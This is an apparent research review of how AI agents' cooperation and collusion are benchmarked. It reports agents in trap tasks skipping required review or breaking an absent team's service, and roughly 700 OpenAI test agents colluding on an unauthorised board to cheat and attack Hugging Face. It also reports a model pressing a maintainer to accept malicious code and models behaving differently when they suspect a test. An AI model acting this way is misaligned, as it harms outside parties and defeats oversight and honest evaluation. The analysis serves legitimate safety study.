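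Some FavorBench tasks were traps, in which the obvious edit would break a service belonging to a team that wasn't present. Every trap also had a safe way to meet the same need, but 43.7% of the favours on these tasks broke the absent team's service. The table gives each model's results, shown as a range where they depended on whether the practice tasks were also traps.

| Model | FavorBench tasks with a favour | Favours on trap tasks that did harm | Adapted CooperBench tasks with a favour |
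|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 67–70% | 25–50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42–60% | 52–70% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 34–43% | 43–75% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29% | 0–1% | 89% |

GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini did less harm after practising on traps, perhaps because they had seen what the reviewer would and wouldn't approve. Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost always found the safe edit but skipped review in 89% of the adapted CooperBench tasks, so a firm that needs every change reviewed, perhaps for legal reasons, couldn't rely on it either.

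The traps were there to catch careless edits, and by default the agents had no information about how the absent team was doing, so the harm figures don't show that the agents were willing to hurt anyone. Ordinary favours would presumably do harm less often, and some managers might even be pleased that work continued while the reviewer was down. But nobody responsible for the other teams had agreed to take that risk.

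Choudhury and colleagues also tested several remedies, but only on GPT-6 Luna. When they told agents to send requests only to the reviewer, direct requests stopped, but owners still did favours in 61% of tasks, down from 86%. Harm per favour on the trap tasks hardly changed. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required eliminated favours. Owners still finished their work, but the blocked agents couldn't finish theirs.

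Reporting back which edit had broken what preserved more of the useful help than the strict rule did. In runs made up entirely of traps, this feedback cut the share of favours that did harm from 43.9% to 20.7%, while favours rose from 77.5% to 87% of tasks. The feedback suits projects where a broken service is a minor problem that someone can repair. Where one bad edit could be disastrous, a one-in-five rate of harm is far too high, and the strict rule is the better choice despite the lost help.

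These results are in tension with the information exchange that Yadav and colleagues ran, in which withholding information was a fault. Training a model to score well on that test might make it worse at leaving a colleague's request for the reviewer to handle.

### Test agents that should have worked alone

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 affected organisations and people outside the tests in which they began. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking exercises that each was supposed to solve alone. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, over six days. These figures come from an outside investigation reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

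Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe that investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and concluded that its agents had used the shared board to coordinate the hack. OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

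The agents were trying to get the answers to their exercises. The exercises measured what each agent could do alone, so sharing solutions broke the terms of the test, even without the attack on another company. Anderson writes that agents seem to have sought out others mainly when they were stuck, and that they used techniques other agents had posted. Some may have succeeded only because of this help. When he wrote in August, he knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group.

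The UK government's AI Security Institute announced the other incident on 4 August. According to Anderson, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a real attack during a cybersecurity test by pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Instances of the model also coordinated with agents in other test runs through public code repositories and used accounts those agents had created. Anderson considers this coordination less serious than that among OpenAI's agents.

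He describes both cases as unsanctioned coordination, because the agents worked together when they were meant to work independently. Both also count as collusion. Judged only on teamwork, the OpenAI agents did well. They pooled what they knew, which most Claude groups in Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment failed to do. When OpenAI cleared the original board without realising what it was, the agents eventually set it up again. A benchmark that rewarded information sharing and persistence would have given them a high score.

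The incident is weak evidence of how often customers' agents would behave this way, because OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests and was using models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Agents also probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. But OpenAI believes that training agents to work as helpers under a lead agent contributed to the incident by making them more willing to defer to other agents. If OpenAI is right, training intended to prevent miscoordination made collusion more likely.

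Anderson expects other kinds of group training to have their own side effects. Agents rewarded for their individual contributions may exaggerate them or hide their work from teammates, and agents trained by competing may learn to exploit each other. A developer that responded to the Hugging Face attack simply by making agents less cooperative could end up with more disputes like the one over the codebase.

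### Counting outsiders and testing refusals

Cooperation tests can account for this by scoring what happens to outsiders. In the bottled-water example, including the buyers turns a fivefold gain into a 25% loss. FavorBench similarly runs the absent team's tests after a favour, then undoes the favour to see whether any failure goes away. This is possible because the designers decided in advance who the outsiders were. In an open-ended task, they would have to guess who might be affected.

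Reporting the outsiders' result separately is also safer than adding it to the players'. If all 100 customers had been willing to pay $3, the agreement would have moved $180 from them to the sellers. The total would have stayed the same, so a benchmark that scored only the total would have missed the cartel.

Another reply is to pair each cooperation test with a collusion test that uses the same skills. For example, two agents might set prices for two shops. The shops belong to one company in the teamwork version and to competitors in the collusion version. Suppose model A agrees on prices in 95% of the teamwork runs and 90% of the collusion runs, while model B does so in 80% and 10%. A teamwork test alone would favour A, but subtracting the collusion rate from the teamwork rate gives A 5 points and B 70. A model that always cooperates, or never does, gets zero.

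Benchmarks should report both rates as well as the gap between them, because developers may differ on whether B's restraint makes up for its weaker teamwork. Developers would also have to be careful about training on the collusion half. Anderson warns that as long as bad behaviour earns a high reward, adding a model to watch for it gives agents a reason to misbehave more subtly, or even to collude in hiding it.

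A tester could also have one agent make an improper request to another and see whether the other refuses. In those five Arena runs, Opus 4.8 never started a cartel but joined when invited. Testers should therefore include such requests, because the model might not have colluded in a market where nobody invited it.

Benchmarks need to count refusals separately from inaction. Owners in FavorBench openly refused in only 1.4% of tasks. When they didn't do the favour, they had usually done nothing or had approved the change without making it. When Choudhury and colleagues cut GPT-6 Luna's turns per task from 15 to 4, the favours disappeared. Once they told it to help where possible, it did favours in 87% of tasks with the same four turns. It had stopped doing favours because it had so few turns, and a tester who counted only favours would have mistaken this for respect for the rules.

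Existing benchmarks partly cover harmful cooperation. FavorBench scores harm to outsiders and records refusals, but it uses small artificial projects and pairs each model only with itself. Huang and colleagues simulate risks that include tacit collusion, and they score each risk by an indicator chosen in advance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has no section on collusion.

None of these combines a teamwork test with a matching collusion test. Anthropic could form such a pair from its hidden-profile groups and its pricing game, but it reported per-model results only for the hidden-profile groups. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Mythos 5, the best of its models at pooling facts, was also the best at fixing prices.

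## Whether cooperation scores measure cooperation

Pairing a teamwork test with a collusion test helps only if each test measures the trait it names (construct validity). A mismatch is easy to see in *CORE* (Pandey, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which scores the "interaction quality" of conversations between models with a formula that rewards varied vocabulary and penalises repetition. Pairs of models chatting with no agenda averaged 0.25, while pairs working together on a puzzle averaged 0.16. Two agents that kept repeating the name of the file they were fixing would probably score badly, even though the repetition might keep them from editing the wrong file.

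### Empty answers recorded as moves

Other faults show up only in the raw transcripts. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) reviewed 1,855 games that seven models had played in the pair's own benchmark, and withdrew several of their published findings.

The benchmark gave each model 1,024 tokens per answer. Models that reason at length often used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned no answer. The software then recorded a fixed move without reporting an error. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that move was to defect. This happened in 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves, or 78%. Even if Kimi K2 had cooperated every time it answered, its recorded cooperation rate would have been 22%. The first release had attributed "strategic defection timing" to the model. In an auction, the fixed move happened to be the ideal bid, so missing answers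 made Kimi K2 look like an expert bidder.

The false moves also distorted the results of models that had answered properly. Playing against forced defections lowered their ratings in the Prisoner's Dilemma by 116–144 points. In a bluffing game, easy wins over silent opponents raised their ratings by 43–176 points. Recorded cooperation fell to 76% over the course of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but cooperation among real answers stayed between 89% and 95%.

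The bluffing game had a second fault. Each player draws a number from 1 to 6 and claims to hold that number or a higher one, and the other player may challenge. A challenger gains 4 for catching a bluff and loses 2 for a false accusation. If *p* is the probability that a claim is a bluff, challenging breaks even when

$$4p - 2(1-p) = 0,$$

which gives *p* = 1/3. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated for the corrected version, players bluff just often enough to keep challengers at that point. They always bluff with a 1 or 2 and never with a higher number, so the bluff rate is 1/3 overall and 2/3 among players holding 1, 2 or 3.

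The first release instead compared the bluff rate among players holding low numbers with a target of 0.340, which it derived from payoffs that the software didn't use. The correct target was 2/3. The recorded bluff rate was also too low because it included the fixed moves, which never bluffed. Among real answers, the rate was about 0.52. Together, these errors made the models seem to have found the ideal strategy almost exactly, because the recorded rate drifted to 0.344 by the last two rounds.

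Pechon-Elkins and Chun now count a move only if it matches what they can recover from the model's raw answer, and drop a model from a game if fewer than half of its moves pass. This leaves four models for testing their original headline claim, a correlation of −0.95 between two social skills, and that is too few for any correlation to reach statistical significance. The filter can't recover the moves Kimi K2 never made, and the answers the model did give may come from easier rounds. A higher token limit and a visible error message would have avoided the problem.

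Mislabelled options can also make cooperation scores misleading. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the size of the stakes changes how models play the Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper describes option A as defection, but in its main payoff table two players who both choose A get 6 each and two who both choose B get 2 each, which makes A the cooperative option. The labels would be right if the numbers were penalties, such as years in prison, but the paper calls them payoffs. Readers therefore can't be sure whether a reported rise in cooperation was actually a fall.

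### The same game in different words

The corrections also reversed a finding about wording. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the bluffing game in three ways and first reported that two of the descriptions eliminated bluffing. Their analysis had looked for the moves in a field that those two versions left blank, and recorded the missing data as zero. The corrected bluff rate for Claude Haiku 4.5, among players with low numbers, is about 0.59 under all three descriptions. For GPT-4o-mini, it rises from 0.08 under the original description to 0.67 and 0.65 under the other two. Those two descriptions omitted the word "bluff" and also reminded the model each round which claims were legal, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered.

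*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects on cooperation itself. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 30 runs for each version of the prompt. The payoffs stayed the same, but the versions differed in how they presented the agent's persona, the game or the record of past rounds. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

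| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75 | 78 | 36 | 8 |
| Framing of the game | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Format of past rounds | 6 | 3 | 14 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time with a plainly worded persona and 23% with a more descriptive version of that persona. Several of the smaller differences could be due to chance, including Gemini's in the last two rows.

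GPT-5.2 was more sensitive to the wording when it played against a copy of itself. The same change of persona moved its cooperation by 75 points against the copy, compared with an average of 27 points against four fixed programs. Probably each copy reacted to the other's defections, so a small initial difference grew. The persona change affected DeepSeek less against its copy than against the programs, so a tester can't correct for wording by applying one standard adjustment to every model.

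Some sensitivity to context is reasonable. People share more readily with friends than with business rivals, and a principal may want an agent to do the same. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that describing a game as sharing between friends instead of as business raises cooperation by 31 percentage points, though it uses results reconstructed from earlier work, not new games. A change in behaviour is harder to defend when the agent's instructions have only been rewritten as a table.

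Wording doesn't always change which model looks more cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reworded a public goods game as a community project. A Llama model still contributed about 94% of its tokens. The rate of free riding by OpenAI's o1-mini fell from 69% to 46%, but it remained far less cooperative than the Llama model. The new wording was tested in only one run, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

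The wording of a prompt can affect cooperation more than the payoffs it lists. In the similarity experiment by Kundu and colleagues, stressing differences between the agents reduced cooperation, but changing the payoffs while keeping the same dilemma had little effect on the models they retested.

A benchmark should use several prompt wordings and publish the results for each. Suppose one model cooperates 95%, 90% and 25% of the time under three wordings, and another cooperates 70% of the time under all three. Both average 70%, but a firm whose prompt resembles the third wording would get much less cooperation from the first model. Ye and colleagues propose that researchers decide in advance which changes should matter, then limit their claims to the conditions under which the result holds.

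### Memorised games and accidental kindness

The Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many textbooks, usually with its solution. A model that recognises the game may repeat that defection is dominant and look selfish, or draw on the fact that reciprocity won famous computer tournaments and look cooperative. Neither response is much evidence of how the model would treat another agent in an unfamiliar dispute.

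*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that models playing repeated games behaved much like the best classical strategies, which start by cooperating, retaliate when provoked and are willing to forgive. But the models adapted to changes in the game less well than people did. A memorised strategy could explain both results, although a model might also adapt poorly for other reasons.

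Replacing "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral labels removes one clue, but the familiar payoffs remain. The models that defected when Cobben and colleagues showed them only the payoffs may have either worked out the equilibrium or recognised the problem. One way to tell which is to change the payoffs so that the textbook answer becomes wrong.

Suppose mutual cooperation still gives each agent 3 and mutual defection 1, but a lone defector and its partner get 2 each instead of 5 and 0. An agent now earns more by cooperating whatever its partner does, getting 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates and 2 instead of 1 if the partner defects. A model that uses these payoffs to maximize its own score will cooperate, while one that repeats the usual answer will still defect. Testers can also keep the original payoffs but disguise the game with an unfamiliar story, such as one about two clinics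 sharing a laboratory.

A model can score well on cooperation without understanding the game, even if it has memorised nothing. One that chooses at random cooperates half the time, which would put it far above GPT-5 Nano's 1.5% in Affonso's games. If the model always picks the first option and the tester always lists cooperation first, it scores 100%. Shuffling the options lowers that to 50%, but the model still looks generous. Tilli raised this objection to simple games. Testers can address it by including cases where the seemingly kind choice hurts everyone. A model that still makes that choice either has not understood the game or is following a rule that ignores consequences.

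A realistic group average is weak evidence that individual models cooperate as people do. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares nine open-weight models with people playing the Prisoner's Dilemma on the same networks. Overall cooperation followed the same course in both, but the models varied less from one another than people do and responded differently to their neighbours' choices. Such differences matter even when the averages match. If half the members of a group always cooperate and half never do, the group cooperates 50% of the time, as does a group in which everyone decides by coin toss. An outsider who deals only with proven cooperators would do well in the first group, but in the second, a partner's past choices would not help the outsider predict the next one.

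### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, or try to work out what the tester wants. The most direct evidence from a group task comes from *Trilemma* (2026), in which agents representing five office workers have to weigh honesty against confidentiality and finishing the job. In 70 runs with open-weight models, each with five agents, 90 of the 350 agents wrote something suggesting that they suspected an evaluation. One reasoned that "the test probably wants me to" keep a colleague's secret. *Trilemma* examined the two agents most relevant to the deception and found that suspicion changed neither whether they deceived nor how.

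That is mildly reassuring, but the comparison depends on what agents wrote. If some agents were suspicious but didn't mention it, they were counted as unsuspecting, which would shrink any difference between the two groups.

Other work suggests that models often suspect they are being tested without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the translations showed signs of test awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. The rate was 26% on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but below 1% in a sample of real conversations. The translations can be wrong, but an error that affected every kind of text equally wouldn't produce such a large gap between tests and real conversations.

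*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. In all six models tested, a probe could distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. Given one of each, the best probe for each model would correctly identify which was which more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. This shows that the models' internal activity contains this information, but not that it affects their behavior.

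To show that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behaviour, researchers have to alter that awareness. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress signs of this awareness. This made misaligned actions more likely in some test scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave. The scenarios did not test cooperation, so the effect on a cooperation score is still uncertain.

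A hypothetical model shows why removing the openly suspicious runs wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose it cooperates 95% of the time when it suspects a test and 60% otherwise. It suspects a test in 26% of runs but writes this down in only 2%. Its overall score is

$$0.26 \times 95 + 0.74 \times 60 = 69.1\%.$$

Excluding the 2% lowers the score only to 68.6%, because most of the runs in which the model suspects a test remain. The model would cooperate about 60% of the time in real use, where it almost never suspects a test.

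Testers can reduce the gap between a model's behavior in tests and in deployment by building tests from ordinary work. They can estimate the remaining gap by suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested and running the same cases again. Outside researchers can suppress this awareness in open-weight models, but for most leading models only the developer has the necessary access.

### New partners in the Concordia contest

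Even a model that plays honestly may have learned to cooperate only with familiar partners or in familiar settings. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, reports the results of a late-2024 contest designed to detect this. The 25 teams that submitted final agents all had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They competed by writing the code around it, which controlled what the model remembered and how it reasoned about each situation.

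Teams practised on public versions of five settings, in which friends chose which pub to visit, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played games such as the Stag Hunt. For the final evaluation, the organisers changed the times, places and numbers of players, and brought in partners the teams had not seen. Some partners were naively generous or stubborn, some cooperated only if others did, and a few offered no real chance to cooperate.

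Each agent played in two kinds of group. In one, the agent and its copies were residents and formed the majority, which tested whether their cooperation could survive a few newcomers, including selfish ones. In the other, the agent was a visitor in the minority and had to work out the group's conventions. A visitor that follows its own convention can do badly, even if that convention is sensible, because the group may follow a different one.

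The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Scores were 10–20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, following conventions, negotiation, coordination or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The organisers had labelled the scenarios before the contest, and they take these drops as a sign that it tested the intended skills. The drops are consistent with that, but a scenario can also be hard because it is long or confusing. Agents did get distracted from their goals, and participants complained that what an agent said often didn't match what it did.

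The main ranking used Elo, a chess rating system in which an agent's rating depends on whom it beats. The organisers also ranked agents by several election rules, treating each scenario as a voter. The agent MegaMind came first by Elo and first or second by every other method. The top five agents then played one another and the rational agent, which served as a baseline. In this second stage, MegaMind came last by Elo, behind the baseline, but fourth by the election rules. The winner of the second stage had come fourth in the first.

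Part of that reversal may be noise. MegaMind's first-stage lead over the eventual winner was 24 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of only

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-24/400}} \approx 53\%.$$

But the partners had also changed, and a method that works against the organisers' characters may fail against other carefully built agents. Developers should report results for each set of partners instead of relying on one overall rank.

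The ranking may also have reflected something besides cooperation. In a survey that 20 teams answered, the teams most experienced with open-source code tended to finish highest, with a correlation of 0.95. Those that rated themselves highly on game theory did slightly worse. Several participants reported much higher scores in practice runs than in the final evaluation, which suggests that they had tuned their agents to the public scenarios. The unseen scenarios exposed this, so part of the low average may come from overfitting rather than a limit on what the agents could do. Gemma 2 also sometimes produced unusable output, and it is far weaker than current models.

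### What the Melting Pot winners were good at

The contest's organisers modelled it on Melting Pot, an earlier competition for agents that learned by trial and error in small two-dimensional worlds. Those agents were not language models, but their results provide the clearest check on whether a cooperation contest rewards cooperation. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used results from 51 unseen scenarios to estimate which abilities contributed to each entry's score.

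The contest's designers had marked which social demands each scenario made, such as reciprocity or following a convention. The researchers kept seven of these demands. For each entry, they estimated its ability to meet each demand and a "base chance" that replaces the ability when a scenario doesn't make that demand. They predicted a score by multiplying the seven resulting numbers, so strength in forgiveness can't make up for ignoring conventions.

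Suppose agent A has a base chance of 0.95 and 0.4 for every ability, while agent B has 0.85 and 0.7. The model gives these predicted scores:

| Scenario | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| No social demands | 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70 | 0.85⁷ ≈ 0.32 |
| Two social demands | 0.95⁵ × 0.4² ≈ 0.12 | 0.85⁵ × 0.7² ≈ 0.22 |

Agent B does better than Agent A only in scenarios that make at least two demands. If a contest includes only the two kinds of scenario in the table, A wins unless more than about 80% of the scenarios make two demands.

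Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the high-scoring entries gained much of their edge where cooperation gave no advantage. These entries had higher base chances, so they did especially well when a scenario made none of the seven demands. Some of them were stronger than low scorers in certain abilities, but others were weaker in reciprocity and convention following, and some low scorers dealt better with newcomers. The entries hardly differed in forgiveness. According to the contest's own report, the winning team wrote rules by hand for particular environments.

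The profiles also have weaknesses. The designers marked time pressure, partner choice and ostracism as present in exactly the same scenarios, so what the researchers call an ability to handle time pressure might equally be skill at choosing partners. Some demands appeared in only a few scenarios, and the researchers interpreted profiles only for entries whose scores the method predicted reasonably well. A high base chance could also reflect general competence, which is useful but shouldn't count as cooperation.

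### Checks on a published score

Each of these faults suggests something that a developer could publish alongside a cooperation score.

| Check | What the developer would publish |
|---|---|
| Real moves | For each model, the share of recorded moves that match its raw answers |
| Correct targets | A recalculation of the best possible play from the payoffs the software used |
| Understanding | Results where the supposedly kind option hurts everyone, with the options shuffled |
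| Wording | Results for each wording and format, including the worst |
| Unfamiliar games | Results after changing the payoffs so that the textbook answer is wrong |
| Test awareness | Results on tasks taken from real work, or with awareness suppressed |
| New partners | Separate results for each set of unseen partners, with the agent in the majority and in the minority |
| Need to cooperate | Separate results for scenarios that require cooperation and those that don't |

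Checking whether the recorded moves were real should come first, because an empty answer recorded as a defection would corrupt most of the other results. This check also takes little work, since the developer already has the transcripts. Testing new partners and suppressing awareness take more work because they require new runs. A developer that can't do those runs could still release its transcripts, as Pechon-Elkins and Chun did, so that outsiders can at least check the moves.

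## Whether cooperation scores predict results in real work

A developer could run every one of those checks and still not know whether the models with the best scores do the best work. That depends on the test's predictive validity, meaning how well its scores forecast outcomes outside the test. Suppose scores and results at work have a correlation of *r*, and both follow a bell curve. A firm that picks the higher-scoring of two models then gets the better worker with probability

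$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}.$$

If a firm picks whichever of two models has the higher cooperation score, its chance of getting the one that does better in real work depends on *r*, the correlation between scores and real-work results. The chance is 50% when *r* is zero, about 60% when it is 0.31 and 75% when it is 0.71. Even at 0.71, a fairly strong correlation, the firm gets the worse model a quarter of the time.

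Rankings often fail to carry over even between two tests of the same kind. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) discusses a competition in which 149 teams entered agents for industrial maintenance. The organisers ranked entries on public tasks and again on hidden ones. The two rankings correlated at 0.69 across 20 entries in planning and at −0.13 across 13 entries in execution. With so few entries, the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45. Deployment differs from a public test much more than a hidden test does.

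### Six games and a scientific report

Only one study so far appears to have compared cooperation scores with the results of teamwork across many models. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters play six economic games, then had teams of the same models work on scientific reports. In the standard version of each game, ten copies of a model play in two groups of five.

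In the weakest-link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus its own effort. If ten players all choose 10, each earns 10. If one chooses 4 and the rest choose 10, that player earns 4 and the other nine lose 2 each. The score is the model's average effort.

In the common-pool game, each player can take up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100, and whatever remains is tripled and split equally. A token left in the pool is worth 3 to the group but only 0.3 to the player who left it. If everyone takes 10, each ends with 10, and if nobody takes anything, each ends with 30. A second version adds sanctions, which let a player give up one token to take two from a member of its group. The score in both versions is how much the model takes.

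The O-Ring game is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each worker withdraws 0 to 10 units from a shared pool of 200 and pays for what it withdraws. A worker's quality is its withdrawal divided by 10, and a team's output depends on the product of its five members' qualities, so one worker who withdraws nothing reduces the output to zero. Output also shrinks as the pool empties. If everyone withdraws *w*, each team produces

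$$1000\left(1-\frac{w}{20}\right)\left(\frac{w}{10}\right)^5.$$

Every worker receives 20 if both teams produce at least 50. Withdrawing 5 each yields about 23, so the project fails and everyone loses 5. Withdrawing 6 each yields about 54, and everyone ends with 14. Withdrawing 10 each also succeeds but leaves everyone with 10. The best withdrawal is 6. The score is the model's average withdrawal.

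The remaining games are a public goods game and a collective-risk game, in which players may lose their savings unless they put enough into a common fund.

For the work itself, four teams of two or three agents handled data, modelling, evaluation and writing in turn. They shared a budget of between $0.50 and $10, and agents received warnings as it ran low. Kumar and colleagues ran this process 17,388 times under 3,473 combinations of model and conditions. GPT-5.4-mini then graded the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

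### What the game scores predicted

The table shows how much higher or lower each grade is, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a game score is one standard deviation higher. The estimates control for the other game scores, model size and three capability benchmarks.

| Game score | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| O-Ring withdrawal | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
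| Amount taken from common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Amount taken when sanctions are possible | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Collective-risk contribution | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Public goods contribution to own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

Every 95% interval excludes zero except the one for +0.043. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a model's cooperative profile predicts how well its teams work, and that games could quickly screen models before an expensive deployment.

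The figures don't show that more cooperative models do better work. Models that made more effort, gave more to either fund or took less under threat of sanctions left more of the report unfinished, so the choice that looks more cooperative went with less complete reports in four of the six games. Greater effort did go with more accurate reports, but the gain was only 0.019. That is less than a tenth of one point on the grader's five-point scale, if the ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

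O-Ring withdrawal is the only score with a sizeable association in the same direction for all three grades, though the association is small for accuracy. In this game, a high withdrawal means that a worker invests heavily in its own quality, and beyond 6 units this mostly wastes money. A worker who has dropped out withdraws nothing, so the score doesn't fit Kumar and colleagues' description of the models that did badly as ones that "withdraw from joint processes". The result makes more sense as evidence about waste, which would plausibly hurt a team on a fixed budget.

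The link between O-Ring withdrawal and poor reports may also reflect a habit of choosing large numbers. Several small models, including Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 1B, took nearly the maximum from the common pool, which looks very selfish, but also made nearly the maximum effort in the weakest-link game, which looks very cooperative. They also put 8.7 to 9.8 tokens a round into a collective fund that needed about 1. A model that answers "10" to everything will have a high O-Ring withdrawal too, and will probably write poor reports for reasons unrelated to cooperation. The controls for size and ability may remove only part of this effect. A tester could check for it by asking players how much to leave in the pool instead of how much to take.

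In one part of the study, Kumar and colleagues changed the agents' behaviour by prompting some of them to reason about what others were thinking, which researchers call theory of mind. These agents played 0.035 closer to the best outcome for the group, on a scale from 0 to 1. On work tasks, the same kind of prompt raised completeness by 0.023 but made no clear difference to accuracy or quality. If better play led directly to better work, all three grades might have risen, but the improvement in play was small, so this is weak evidence against a link.

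### Forty-one models, not 3,473 cases

A model's game scores are the same in every condition in which it works. Running Llama 3.3 70B under another budget improves the estimate of how well it writes reports, but doesn't add another example of how game scores relate to report quality. The study has 41 such examples, from only 12 model families. Models in the same family may resemble one another, so the effective number could be lower.

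Researchers usually handle this by adding a term for each model (a random effect) that absorbs whatever makes its results consistently better or worse than predicted. Kumar and colleagues included one when analysing the games but not when predicting the reports. Their intervals for the reports are therefore too narrow. If *m* is the number of conditions per model and *ρ* is the share of the unexplained variation that lies between models, the intervals should be wider by a factor of roughly

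$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With about 85 conditions per model, the intervals should be about three times as wide if *ρ* is only 0.1. The interval for weakest-link effort and accuracy would then run from about −0.015 to 0.053, so that association could easily be chance. The interval for O-Ring withdrawal and completeness would run from −0.30 to −0.16. This finding is much less likely to be chance, although a larger *ρ* would weaken it too.

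The analysis also fits 11 model characteristics, six from games and five others, to those 41 cases. Eleven columns of random numbers would, on average, account for about 28% (11/40) of the differences between 41 models. A convincing test would fit the relationship on some model families and predict the results of the others. Kumar and colleagues have released their code and data, so anyone could try this without running another agent.

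The two common-pool games show how unstable the estimates may be. Taking more is associated with much higher quality in the game without sanctions, but much lower quality in the game with them. Kumar and colleagues suggest that what matters is how a model responds to possible punishment. But the games are so alike that a model's scores in them are probably close to each other, and if so, it is hard to separate their effects statistically, a problem called collinearity.

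A model that scores one standard deviation above average in both games has a predicted quality 0.131 above average (0.651 − 0.520). If it scored 1.2 standard deviations above average in the game without sanctions and 0.8 in the game with them, that figure would rise to 0.365. With the scores swapped, it would fall to −0.103. Small errors in the game scores could therefore change the prediction from above average to below average.

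A check in the paper's appendix fits this explanation. The main analysis used the report grades to help estimate the game scores. A firm screening a new model could not do this because it would have no grades yet. When Kumar and colleagues estimated the game scores separately from the grades, the two coefficients for quality shrank in size to 0.418 and −0.261, while their sum changed only slightly, from 0.131 to 0.157. The data seem to contain some information about how much a model takes overall, and much less about its response to sanctions. A more direct test would use a single score for how much less a model takes once sanctions become possible.

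The outcome also differs from real work because the datasets were synthetic, every agent in a run used the same model, and nobody needed the reports. The AI grader had the right answers, but its accuracy ratings correlated at only 0.59 with those of a second AI grader. On 50 reports that human experts also rated, the first grader's accuracy ratings differed from theirs by an average of 0.76 points out of five. Random errors of that size would mostly average out over thousands of reports, but a consistent preference for one model's style would not.

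### From one test to the next

If games measure a stable disposition, a model's behaviour in one game should at least predict its behaviour in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that it does. The paper fits a description of a model's choices in one game and uses it to predict that model's choices in another. For the three models tested, these predictions were usually more accurate than assuming the model would play as well as possible. Predictions based on a collective-risk game were the most accurate, but those based on a common-pool game were less accurate than that assumption for group outcomes in a public goods game.

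The number of players also matters. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of a model had to coordinate without communicating. Many models beat the Nash equilibrium in most of the two-player games, but most models fell below it in team games with three options. A firm that tested only pairs could have expected much better results from teams than it got. Economists have similar doubts about experiments with people. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) cites evidence that people asked to share money become less generous when they can also take some.

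*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) presents the most thorough test of current models as teammates. It put 19 models through 240 tasks in which a scripted teammate causes a problem, for example by hiding misconduct or pressing for an unsafe shortcut. A model's score counts only the tasks it can solve alone. Repeated runs correlated at 0.98 or higher, and the rankings on public and private tasks put about 94% of pairs of models in the same order. The test is therefore very consistent, but the paper also leaves open whether it predicts how larger teams of mixed models perform.

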